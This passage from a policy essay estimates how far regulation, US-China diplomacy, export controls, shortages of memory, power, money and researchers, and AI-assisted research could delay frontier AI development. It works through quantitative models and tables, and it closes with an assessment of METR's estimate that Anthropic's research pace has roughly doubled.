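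These estimates are very uncertain. They also assume that the waiting period starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, while Amodei would apply it only to models with significantly greater capabilities. The true delay would probably be shorter. Even the highest figure, five months, is well below the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain.

Lifland would rather cap the compute companies may use for AI research. Amodei prefers thresholds based on capability and safety, which are closer to what people worry about. But those thresholds would require officials to judge whether a model is safe enough to continue developing, and nobody has a reliable way to do that. A compute cap is cruder, but inspectors would mainly have to count and measure. Since companies would have a strong incentive to dispute any judgement that stopped them, a compute cap may well be the better rule for now.

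### Washington and Beijing

An American law can't bind Chinese companies, so much depends on whether the two governments are in an assurance game themselves. They could be, judging by Bessent's remark that America can't pause because China won't. But according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins", which sounds more like a prisoner's dilemma. A president who believes that would keep racing even if inspectors proved that China had stopped.

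China's government also rejected the call for a slowdown. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, complained of fearmongering and malicious competition. Amodei had warned in his essay that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world, so Beijing's reaction is unsurprising.

The two governments did agree in September to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the Americans wrote "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese wrote "AI". The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) that Bessent later said he expected the governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

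Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent announced that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But on the day of the meeting, Trump told other Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle SI", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

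None of this limits how fast either country develops AI. A channel for reporting accidents could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but a government can report every accident promptly and still develop AI as fast as it can. Shared testing methods are more promising, because the two sides would need them to check compliance with a later agreement. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends using the dialogue to prepare ways to verify limits on automated AI research.

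Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a much more ambitious agreement. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, but people could keep using current AI systems. Verification is central to the plan because the two governments don't trust each other. Without routine inspections, a country can break a treaty in secret, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons programme.

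If either government thinks winning is worth more than stopping safely, such an agreement would also have to include penalties. No court can fine the United States or China, so each would have to threaten the other with measures such as trade sanctions or a return to racing.

### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that make powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The law presumes that these duties apply once training has used more than 10^25 computing operations, but it does not limit how much computing a company may use. The European Commission can have a dangerous model withdrawn from the European market, but the company could continue to develop its successor in California.

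The AI Act also has rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and lending. In July 2026 the EU postponed many of these rules to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The postponement makes AI easier to adopt in Europe for a while, but it probably has little effect on the pace of invention.

California requires large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state and to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. Both states require developers to publish documents describing the capabilities and risks of their models, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

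Neither state limits how fast companies can develop AI. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, but Anthropic raised 81,000 times that amount in its stock-market listing. A fine of that size may persuade a company to file its paperwork, but it is far less than the company would lose by falling behind its competitors.

Companies may also comply with these laws without changing what they do. According to thezvi, Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and kept a separate policy for its real decisions. He worries that a less careful company could easily write a risk report that satisfied a regulator but revealed very little.

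Regulators would need experts to notice problems. In 2025 the European Commission said its AI Office had more than 125 staff, whose work included promoting AI in Europe as well as enforcing the law. Anthropic alone is moving roughly that many people into safety and related work. Amodei's proposed agency would have a harder job than any existing regulator, since it would have to decide whether several companies' unreleased models were safe enough to train further. With too few experts, it might approve whatever companies sent it, or take so long that its backlog limited how fast AI advanced.

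### Export controls and the gap with China

The clearest case of a government limiting access to compute is the United States' restrictions on foreign buyers. Since October 2022, it has required licences to export its most advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies have partly avoided the controls by smuggling chips and renting computers in other countries.

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from using data centres abroad. Exporters now need a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Trump has suggested that he might let Nvidia sell Blackwell chips to China after two or three years, when better ones exist.

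Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, cites this estimate but argues that the true lead is about two months longer, because American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them.

The gap between American and Chinese AI companies is smaller than compute alone would predict. IFP estimates that the top American companies have about sixteen times as much AI compute as Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. It thinks Chinese companies close about half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic has accused the Chinese company Alibaba of a distillation campaign involving 151 million exchanges with Anthropic's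 models. Anthropic also says that new safeguards have cut the data such campaigns can collect by 90 to 99 per cent, but it expects attackers to find ways around them.

Export controls may not account for the whole 13 months. American companies spend so much on compute that they might have had more of it anyway, and these estimates don't separate the two causes. As long as American companies are ahead, the controls delay Chinese developers but not the frontier, so their direct effect is on who builds advanced AI first.

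They may still make a slowdown easier, because a country with a longer lead can give up more of it without falling behind. ChinaTalk argues that American companies could give up a large share of their compute without losing first place, since each step in capability takes several times more compute than the last. As a rough calculation from IFP's figures, if 16 times as much compute (four doublings) is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth about 3.25 months.

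| Share of compute that US companies give up | Lead if China can't copy | Lead if copying recovers half | Lead if copying always recovers 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 9.8 months | 4.9 months | 3.3 months |
| Three-quarters | 6.5 months | 3.3 months | None |

The result depends a lot on how copying works. The assumption that copying recovers half seems more realistic, because Chinese companies have less to copy when the Americans are only slightly ahead. But the calculation also assumes that China's compute stays the same, which is unlikely to last.

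American companies would lose less of their lead by holding back releases, because Chinese companies would have to wait for new models to copy. ChinaTalk gives the example of American companies keeping each model private for an extra six months. If copying saves China about six months, the gap might hardly change. However, the American companies would continue to improve their models in private, so a release delay would not by itself slow frontier AI development.

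Amodei wants to tighten export controls and negotiate with China at the same time. The controls could let the United States slow down on its own for several months, and they might give Beijing a reason to bargain. They also make it harder for Beijing to believe that Washington wants a safer race and not just a Chinese defeat. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious, and resume only if Beijing refused a deal.

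## Whether shortages of chips, power and money can slow AI

A compute cap like the one Lifland proposes would create a shortage deliberately, but AI companies already face several unplanned ones. To add computing capacity, a company needs processors, memory, a building, electricity, and funding long before customers pay. If one of these is missing, spending more on the others doesn't help.

### Memory

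Frontier developers mostly use processors designed by Nvidia, Google or Amazon. These need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of chips that pass data to the processors extremely quickly. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate the memory market. According to *How AI boom is exhausting memory supply, sending RAM prices soaring* (Sharma, 2026), making one bit of HBM uses the capacity for about three bits of ordinary memory. Every order for AI chips therefore leaves less memory for laptops and phones.

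According to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, the research firm Counterpoint estimates that global revenue from DRAM, the main type of working memory, rose 369 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Shipments rose only about 4 per cent. Those figures imply that the average price rose to about four and a half times its level a year earlier.

Buyers are therefore spending much more money without getting much more memory. The Korean brokerage KB Securities expects the largest cloud companies to invest $1.3 trillion in AI infrastructure in 2027, 60 per cent more than in 2026, according to Kim in *AI spending surge could trigger unprecedented memory chip shortage, KB Securities warns*. It also expects memory's share of that investment to rise from 40 to 57 per cent. If both forecasts are right, spending on everything except memory will grow by only about 15 per cent. KB Securities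 was also telling clients that shares in Samsung and SK Hynix were far too cheap, so its forecasts deserve some caution.

People in the industry disagree about how long the memory shortage will last. The head of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, expects the worst to continue until mid-2027 and doesn't expect supply to match demand before late 2028 (Herbst 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*). SK Hynix expects demand to exceed capacity until 2030 (Root.cz, *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix*). Memory makers gain when customers expect scarcity, and SK Hynix has already signed long-term contracts for more than half of its planned capacity for 2027 and 2028. But factories are slow to build, and one of SK Hynix's new plants, which will cost $13 billion, won't open until 2030.

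Memory looks like the tightest constraint at the moment. If AI companies had large numbers of processors they couldn't plug in, they would have little reason to pay such high prices for more memory. This evidence isn't conclusive, because buyers who fear a shortage also order early. Chris Bryant of Bloomberg, quoted in The Week's *Data centers*, warns that AI companies could end up with too many chips and too few working data centres.

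### Power

A company can build a data centre in one to three years, but new grid infrastructure can take five to fifteen, according to the research firm GlobalData. GlobalData also found that projects now wait just over two years between announcement and the start of construction, up from about 18 months for those begun between 2020 and mid-2025 (IT-Online, *ESG, infrastructure constraints put AI progress at risk*, 2026). In Europe's main data-centre hubs, developers can wait seven to ten years for a grid connection.

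Some warnings about shortages are exaggerated. TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* claims that American data centres need ten times as much power as they can get. The figures behind this, from the insurance broker Howden, are growth rates. Since 2000, data centres' demand has grown by 19 per cent a year and the grid by 2 per cent. Data centres accounted for about 5 per cent of grid capacity in 2025, and at the same rates they would account for about 11 per cent in 2030. That would seriously strain the grid, but it is far from a tenfold shortfall. Howden expects the hardware shortage to ease by late 2027 or early 2028, but power to remain short after that.

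Companies can get electricity faster by generating it themselves than by waiting for the grid. Anthropic, for example, is investing $3.4 billion in gas turbines at its data centres. But generating power on site also faces obstacles. In New Mexico, state regulators blocked a gas pipeline that was to supply a site called Project Jupiter, and Oracle gave formal notice to protect itself financially in case the project is delayed or cancelled.

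### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026 Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the data centres applying to join the state's grid and told regulators to pause connections until it was complete, as Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) reported. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which operates the grid, postponed its study of how much power the first batch of large projects could receive. It also stopped allowing data centres that use 75 megawatts or more to switch on, so the pause could affect finished buildings as well as planned ones.

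In September Abbott also halted environmental permits for data centres. These resumed in mid-November, and many people thought the whole freeze was over. According to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, only the permit pause had ended, and by 28 November there was no public sign that ERCOT had lifted the grid pause. Regulators plan to discuss the audit on 17 December, by which time the grid pause will have lasted four and a half months if nobody lifts it sooner. It could last much longer, because Abbott lost his bid for re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who promised to keep approvals paused until legislators pass new laws, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

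The pause is less dramatic than the size of the queue suggests. Large users have asked ERCOT for 474 gigawatts, about five times Texas's record peak demand, and data centres account for roughly 90 per cent of the requests. Many of these projects will never be built. In September ERCOT put 66.4 gigawatts of the requests in its top tier and excluded 302.2 gigawatts from the first study. Outsiders can't easily check the rest, since by 3 December only six of more than 400 projects had indicated that they would publish their audit answers, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

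Developers can also avoid the pause by building in another state. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) notes that the pause may not apply to about fifty Texas counties outside ERCOT's region, or to sites that rely entirely on their own generators.

A pause in one state might do little to slow frontier AI, as a rough calculation shows. If Texas supplied a fifth of the world's new AI capacity (a share invented for this example) and added none for five months, the world's new capacity that year would fall by a fifth of five-twelfths, or about 8 per cent. If new capacity were otherwise growing 2.5-fold a year, the industry would make up that shortfall in about five weeks.

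A pause across many states would matter more. *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026) cites an estimate by the analytics firm Orennia that the November midterm elections put 191 gigawatts of planned data centres at new risk, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Financial Times research, cited in Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays*, found that more than 1,000 American communities tried to restrict AI infrastructure in 2026.

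### How fast compute is growing

So far these shortages have not clearly slowed the growth of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth was much faster in 2023, at sixfold, but that slowdown came before the worst of the memory shortage. There are hints of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may just reflect the wait for Nvidia's next chips.

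Epoch AI's August 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined whether the compute used in the largest training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year. It considered limits from power, chip production, training data, and the unavoidable delays in the training computation itself. It concluded that runs of 2 × 10^29 operations, about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, would likely be feasible by 2030. The Decoder reported that power and chip production looked like the biggest obstacles.

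The forecast did well in its first year. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. That was about 25 times as many as for GPT-4, released 28 months earlier, so the record grew almost exactly fourfold a year. Reaching the level forecast for 2030 would take a 400-fold increase over Grok 4. A company would get there in late 2029 if growth continued at four times a year, but not until early 2032 at 2.5 times a year. Developers have disclosed little about their training runs since Grok 4, so it is hard to say which path they are on.

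The 2024 study assessed what was technically feasible, not what voters and investors would accept. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in 2025, still projects continued growth through the decade, but it lists investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons the trend might break.

### Why shortages reach the frontier late

Frontier developers can take a larger share of the world's AI compute, so their own compute can grow faster than the total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The five developers with the most compute probably used less than half together. The rest went to other uses, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see on social media.

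A developer can pay for access to that remainder. In spring 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2. By the third quarter, Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

The leading companies can't increase their compute faster than the world's total indefinitely. If the top two had a fifth of the world's compute and quadrupled it every year while the total tripled, they would have about 80 per cent of it within five years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's, which has lately multiplied by 2.5 to 3 each year.

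Customer demand may cause a shortage of computing capacity sooner. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them is growing 3.4-fold. Companies therefore have to choose between serving customers and training the next model. Epoch AI has estimated that training, experiments and running models for users each account for about a third of AI's power use.

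Suppose a developer triples its compute in a year, but the share used to serve customers rises from one-third to two-thirds. The compute left for training and experiments grows by only 50%. The company could protect its research by raising prices or moving customers to smaller models, but those customers help pay for the research.

### How long a shortage would delay AI

Better algorithms let developers do more with the same compute. Effective compute combines the two by multiplying the quantity of compute by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If compute grows by a factor of c each year and algorithms become a times as efficient, the number of years needed for a thousandfold gain in effective compute is:

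t = ln(1000) / ln(c × a)

Epoch AI estimates that compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If that continues and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and increases a thousandfold in about 2.6 years. With the same algorithmic progress, a thousandfold increase takes about 3.4 years if compute grows 2.5-fold a year, and about 6.3 years if compute stops growing.

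| Yearly growth in compute | Algorithms improve 2× a year | Algorithms improve 3× a year | Algorithms improve 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 3.0 years | 2.6 years | 1.8 years |
| 2.5× | 4.3 years | 3.4 years | 2.1 years |
| None | 10.0 years | 6.3 years | 3.0 years |

Halving the growth of compute therefore causes a delay of about ten months if algorithms improve threefold a year. This is longer than the delay most of the voluntary measures under discussion would achieve, and close to the lower end of the year or two that Amodei wants. A delay of roughly the same length would follow if frontier developers used up the rest of the world's compute and their own could then grow only as fast as the world's total.

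The result depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve, and estimates of that vary widely. Epoch AI finds that the cost of getting a fixed level of performance from a language model has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level chosen. Cheaper chips and price competition contribute to that fall, so it doesn't directly measure progress in algorithms, but the range shows how much estimates can depend on the choice of test.

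The calculation also treats compute and algorithms as independent, and they probably aren't. Researchers need compute to test new methods, and they increasingly use AI systems, which run on the same chips, to do some of the research. If halving compute growth also slowed algorithmic progress from threefold to twofold a year, the thousandfold gain would take 4.3 years, and the delay would grow from about ten months to about 21. But scarcity also gives companies a strong reason to look for more efficient methods, which could shorten the delay.

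### Whether the money will last

Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1 per cent of world output. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the biggest builders' capital spending has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4, in line with an earlier projection. KB Securities' figure of $1.3 trillion for 2027 suggests that these companies do not intend to stop.

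Revenue has also grown very fast. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was approaching $45 billion by May. Demand also seems to exceed supply, since the hourly price of renting an AI processor rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026. If companies had built far more capacity than customers wanted, they would normally have had to cut their prices.

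The case for a bust starts with how companies fund their AI spending. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Companies in that position have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings, so they depend more on what investors think.

Some investors have become more cautious. In October, Hindustan Times, citing the Financial Times, reported that the price of several AI infrastructure companies' debt had fallen sharply and that CoreWeave, which rents out AI compute, had lost almost a quarter of its market value in a week. OpenAI delayed its stock-market listing, and several smaller companies delayed or shelved theirs. Analysts at Bernstein considered only about 35 per cent of planned American data-centre projects credible.

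Construction delays can make the financial trouble worse. If a data centre opens late, some customers may cancel their contracts, leaving its owner with debt and no tenant. Larger projects also take longer to complete. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* notes that xAI finished Colossus in 122 days, while Meta's Hyperion, about five times as large, will take four to five years. An investor who waits four years for a building has to commit to the next one without knowing whether the first will make money.

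Even without a panic, the present growth rate can't last much longer. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers run out of spare compute to take over, sustaining fourfold growth would require capital spending to more than double every year. Three doublings from $1 trillion would take it to $8 trillion, nearly 8 per cent of current annual world output. Epoch thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

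### What a bust would do

A fall in spending would not shrink the supply of compute, because existing chips would keep working and companies would still buy some new ones. Suppose new capacity has been growing 2.5 times a year and then spending freezes. AI chips have historically become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year, so the same budget would buy more compute each year. Ignoring chips that wear out, the world's compute would grow by 78 per cent in the first year. If spending halved instead, compute would still grow by 39 per cent that year.

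If frontier developers kept their share of the total and algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a thousandfold gain in effective compute would take about 4.5 years with frozen spending and 4.9 years with halved spending. That is about 2 and 2.4 years longer than if compute grew fivefold a year. Halving spending adds only about 0.4 years to the delay from freezing it, because most of the delay comes from losing exponential growth in spending. Both delays would be longer if expensive memory stopped chips from becoming more cost-effective, which is a real possibility at present.

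A bust could also change who builds advanced AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, while Google and Meta own about a third of the world's supply and have large advertising businesses to pay for it. If investors lost confidence, the companies with other profits could keep training models and might hire the others' researchers. The surviving companies might even pay less for compute. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, notes the risk that today's shortage will lead to overcapacity later.

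### What would make the delay long

Shortages usually prompt efforts to end them. Memory makers use the income from high prices to build new factories, developers who can't get a grid connection buy turbines or look for another site, and engineers find ways to use fewer chips. These efforts take time, but they make a shortage much more likely to delay advanced AI than to prevent it.

A long delay would therefore require something that also blocks these responses. If many states and countries refused to connect new data centres, companies couldn't just move. If investors lost money in a crash, they might be unwilling to finance another build-out even after memory became cheap again. A shortage that limited research as much as training would also have longer-lasting effects, because better algorithms would no longer make up for the missing chips.

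If compute stopped growing and algorithms improved by a factor of only 1.5 a year, a thousandfold gain in effective compute would take 17 years. The present shortages are far from stopping compute growth, since the world's AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. Growth would stop only if companies bought no more chips than they needed to replace old ones. A strict enough government limit could cause that, but a memory shortage or an ordinary bust probably wouldn't.

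## Whether a shortage of researchers can slow AI

Better algorithms can make up for missing chips, but somebody has to invent them, and Drago considers AI more short of talent than any other field in recent memory. He argues that capital doesn't reliably turn into AI progress because so few people meaningfully advance the frontier.

As evidence, he says that Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars, and that the researcher agreed only after the company had reportedly added half a billion more. This suggests that the researcher's skills were scarce, but not that the field would have slowed without him. If a company plans to spend $100 billion on compute, someone whose ideas make that compute 1.5 per cent more productive is worth $1.5 billion to it. We should therefore expect enormous pay when companies have a lot of compute and good ideas make it more productive. The researcher also already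 worked in AI, so the offer mainly affected which company got his ideas.

A better test of Drago's claim would measure how much progress depends on particular people. Anthropic showed METR its headcounts and its attribution of progress to specific staff, according to the extracts in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Outsiders mostly have to rely on salaries and job moves.

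Governments can make researchers scarcer by restricting immigration. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, which American employers use to hire skilled foreigners. The fee matters little to a company that bids a billion dollars for one person, but it might matter to a university or a small start-up. A researcher who can't move to California may do similar work in London or Beijing. The field loses something if she has fewer chips there, but much of the effect is on which country benefits from her work.

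### How researchers and compute combine

How much a shortage of researchers matters depends on whether compute can take their place. Economists often describe this with a production function, a formula that gives output from inputs. In the version with constant elasticity of substitution, research output R depends on research compute K and labour L:

R = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

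Here γ is the weight on compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like taxis and drivers. When σ is one, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ). When σ is infinite, the inputs are perfect substitutes.

The table gives research output as a multiple of its starting level, with equal weights and unchanged compute. It assumes that researchers and compute start in balance.

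| Elasticity | Labour halves | Labour grows tenfold | Labour grows a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2.58 | 0.73 | 4.6 | 35 |
| Perfect substitutes | 0.75 | 5.5 | 50.5 |

Halving the number of researchers leaves between 67 and 75 per cent of output at any elasticity from 0.5 upwards. At an elasticity of zero, a laboratory with just enough researchers to keep its computers busy loses half its output, while one with twice as many as it needs loses nothing. The elasticity matters much more for large increases in labour, which could occur if AI systems can do researchers' work.

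Equal weights are only a convenient assumption. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that labour accounts for about 70 per cent of American spending on research and development. With that weight and an elasticity of one, halving the number of researchers would reduce output to 62 per cent of its original level. AI developers spend unusually heavily on compute, so their weight on labour is probably lower.

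These losses can be converted into a rough delay by assuming that compute grows fivefold a year, that algorithms would normally become three times as efficient each year, and that the growth rate of their efficiency falls in proportion to research output. If every company permanently lost half its AI researchers at once, a thousandfold gain in effective compute would arrive about three and a half to five months later, for elasticities of 0.5 or more. If compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, the delay would be about six and a half to nine months, because progress would depend more on algorithms.

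That is a short delay for losing half the field, and no visa fee or wave of resignations is likely to cause so large a loss. But the formula measures labour by useful work rather than headcount. If Drago is right that a few researchers do most of the work that matters, losing a small number of them could halve the labour input.

### What the elasticity might be

The best attempt to measure the elasticity produced two incompatible answers. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period, so they could estimate how strongly the companies shifted towards compute.

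In the basic model, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers is 2.58. When researchers became 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute, companies used about 2.6 per cent more compute per employee, which suggests that compute can replace researchers quite easily.

Their other model replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models. The estimated elasticity is then −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The estimates from the two models differ because frontier models grew so fast that the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, even though each unit of compute became cheaper.

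A shortage of researchers could slow AI, because more researchers can design experiments carefully, choose the promising ones and test ideas on small models first. But the effect may be limited, since ideas eventually have to be tested at full scale, however carefully researchers think them through.

The data can't settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had only one source for research compute, a press report about how OpenAI divided its spending in 2024, and from it they assumed that every company had always used a third as much compute for research as for training. That assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, though it is one of the inputs their second model is supposed to study. They warn that their estimate of research compute could be badly wrong. Their headcounts also include operations and product staff, and they estimated some wages from job advertisements and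 similar sources.

Other researchers have mostly assumed an elasticity for their models. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) used a value of one and checked how its results would change if scientists were harder to replace. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes a value below one, but for substitution between research tasks, not between people and compute. At present, no range much narrower than near zero to well above two seems defensible.

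### Departures that create rivals

When researchers leave a company, its progress may slow, but many of them do the same work elsewhere. The clearest case is Anthropic, which Dario Amodei and several colleagues founded in 2021 after leaving OpenAI. Three years later, its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI had also continued to advance, so the researchers' departure gave the field a second frontier developer.

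Under this formula, researchers who leave a laboratory need little compute to make up for the output it loses. With equal weights on researchers and compute and an elasticity of one, a laboratory that loses a fifth of its researchers loses about 11 per cent of its research output. If the leavers raise enough money for 6 per cent as much compute as their old employer has, their own output makes up the whole loss. Investors have often been willing to give famous researchers far more than they need to get started.

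Combined output doesn't determine how fast the frontier advances, though. When researchers leave to start a rival company and both companies keep their methods secret, they repeat some of each other's work, and the new one may need years to catch up. Until it does, the world's best model may come later than if everyone had stayed. After that, the additional competitor may speed everyone up.

Two other start-ups took experienced people away from the largest developers. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and said it would release nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines Lab in 2025, and its first product helped customers adapt existing models. But those developers soon hired some of the start-ups' leaders. Safe Superintelligence's chief executive,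 Daniel Gross, went to Meta in 2025, and two of Thinking Machines' co-founders returned to OpenAI in January 2026.

A company that loses researchers may also free up compute for another developer. By February 2026 half of xAI's twelve founders had left, and that spring the company agreed to rent Colossus 1 to Anthropic. The deal may have had nothing to do with the departures, but it shows that other companies can use a struggling developer's chips.

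Departures would delay frontier AI by much only if the people who left stopped working on it and others couldn't replace them. A researcher who retires or moves to another field reduces the total effort, but one who leaves to start a company usually doesn't.

### Can AI do the missing researchers' work?

AI systems already do some of the work that companies would otherwise need more researchers to do. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its AI model, Claude, led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised Claude's work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the research and development Claude led.

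Claude's share of the work doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and people did the remaining 74 per cent at their old pace, the work overall would go 35 per cent faster. The true gain could be larger, because people also use Claude for the other 74 per cent, or smaller if Claude leads mostly routine work. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolates the trend to Claude leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. This is a long extrapolation from a short record, and it is less reliable if the last tasks are the hardest to automate.

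METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's pace of AI R&D had roughly doubled compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but allowed that the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times the old pace. To reach this estimate, METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August to October and interviewed about fifteen people there.

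The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included every developer's models, the estimate fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

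The index also favours work that a program can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned the acceleration might not extend to messier tasks. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended this in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a fair reason to withhold them, but readers cannot check the report's conclusion without them.

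### Twice as fast, or not quite

Anthropic's August risk report said that AI had made the company's research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests no longer registered further improvements in its models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was more equivocal. Its central estimate was just under a twofold speed-up, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but it also called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

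The two organisations disagree less than the headlines suggest, because they measured different things. METR compared the pace of progress with that of an earlier period, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the increase. If progress doubled and AI caused 80 per cent of the gain, then without the additional help from AI, progress would have run at 1.2 times the old pace. That help therefore sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which is less than a doubling.

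Even that may overstate AI's contribution. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but researchers also use compute for experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that once AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for testing their ideas. It models progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45 and concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. AI would then have made progress at most a third faster.

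Tadepalli's distinction matters for a company that is short of staff, because AI would replace its missing researchers much less well if the company couldn't also get more compute. The distinction matters less for explaining what happened at Anthropic. The extra compute was arguably useful there only because AI had given researchers more ideas to test, so AI could reasonably get some of the credit for the compute's contribution too.

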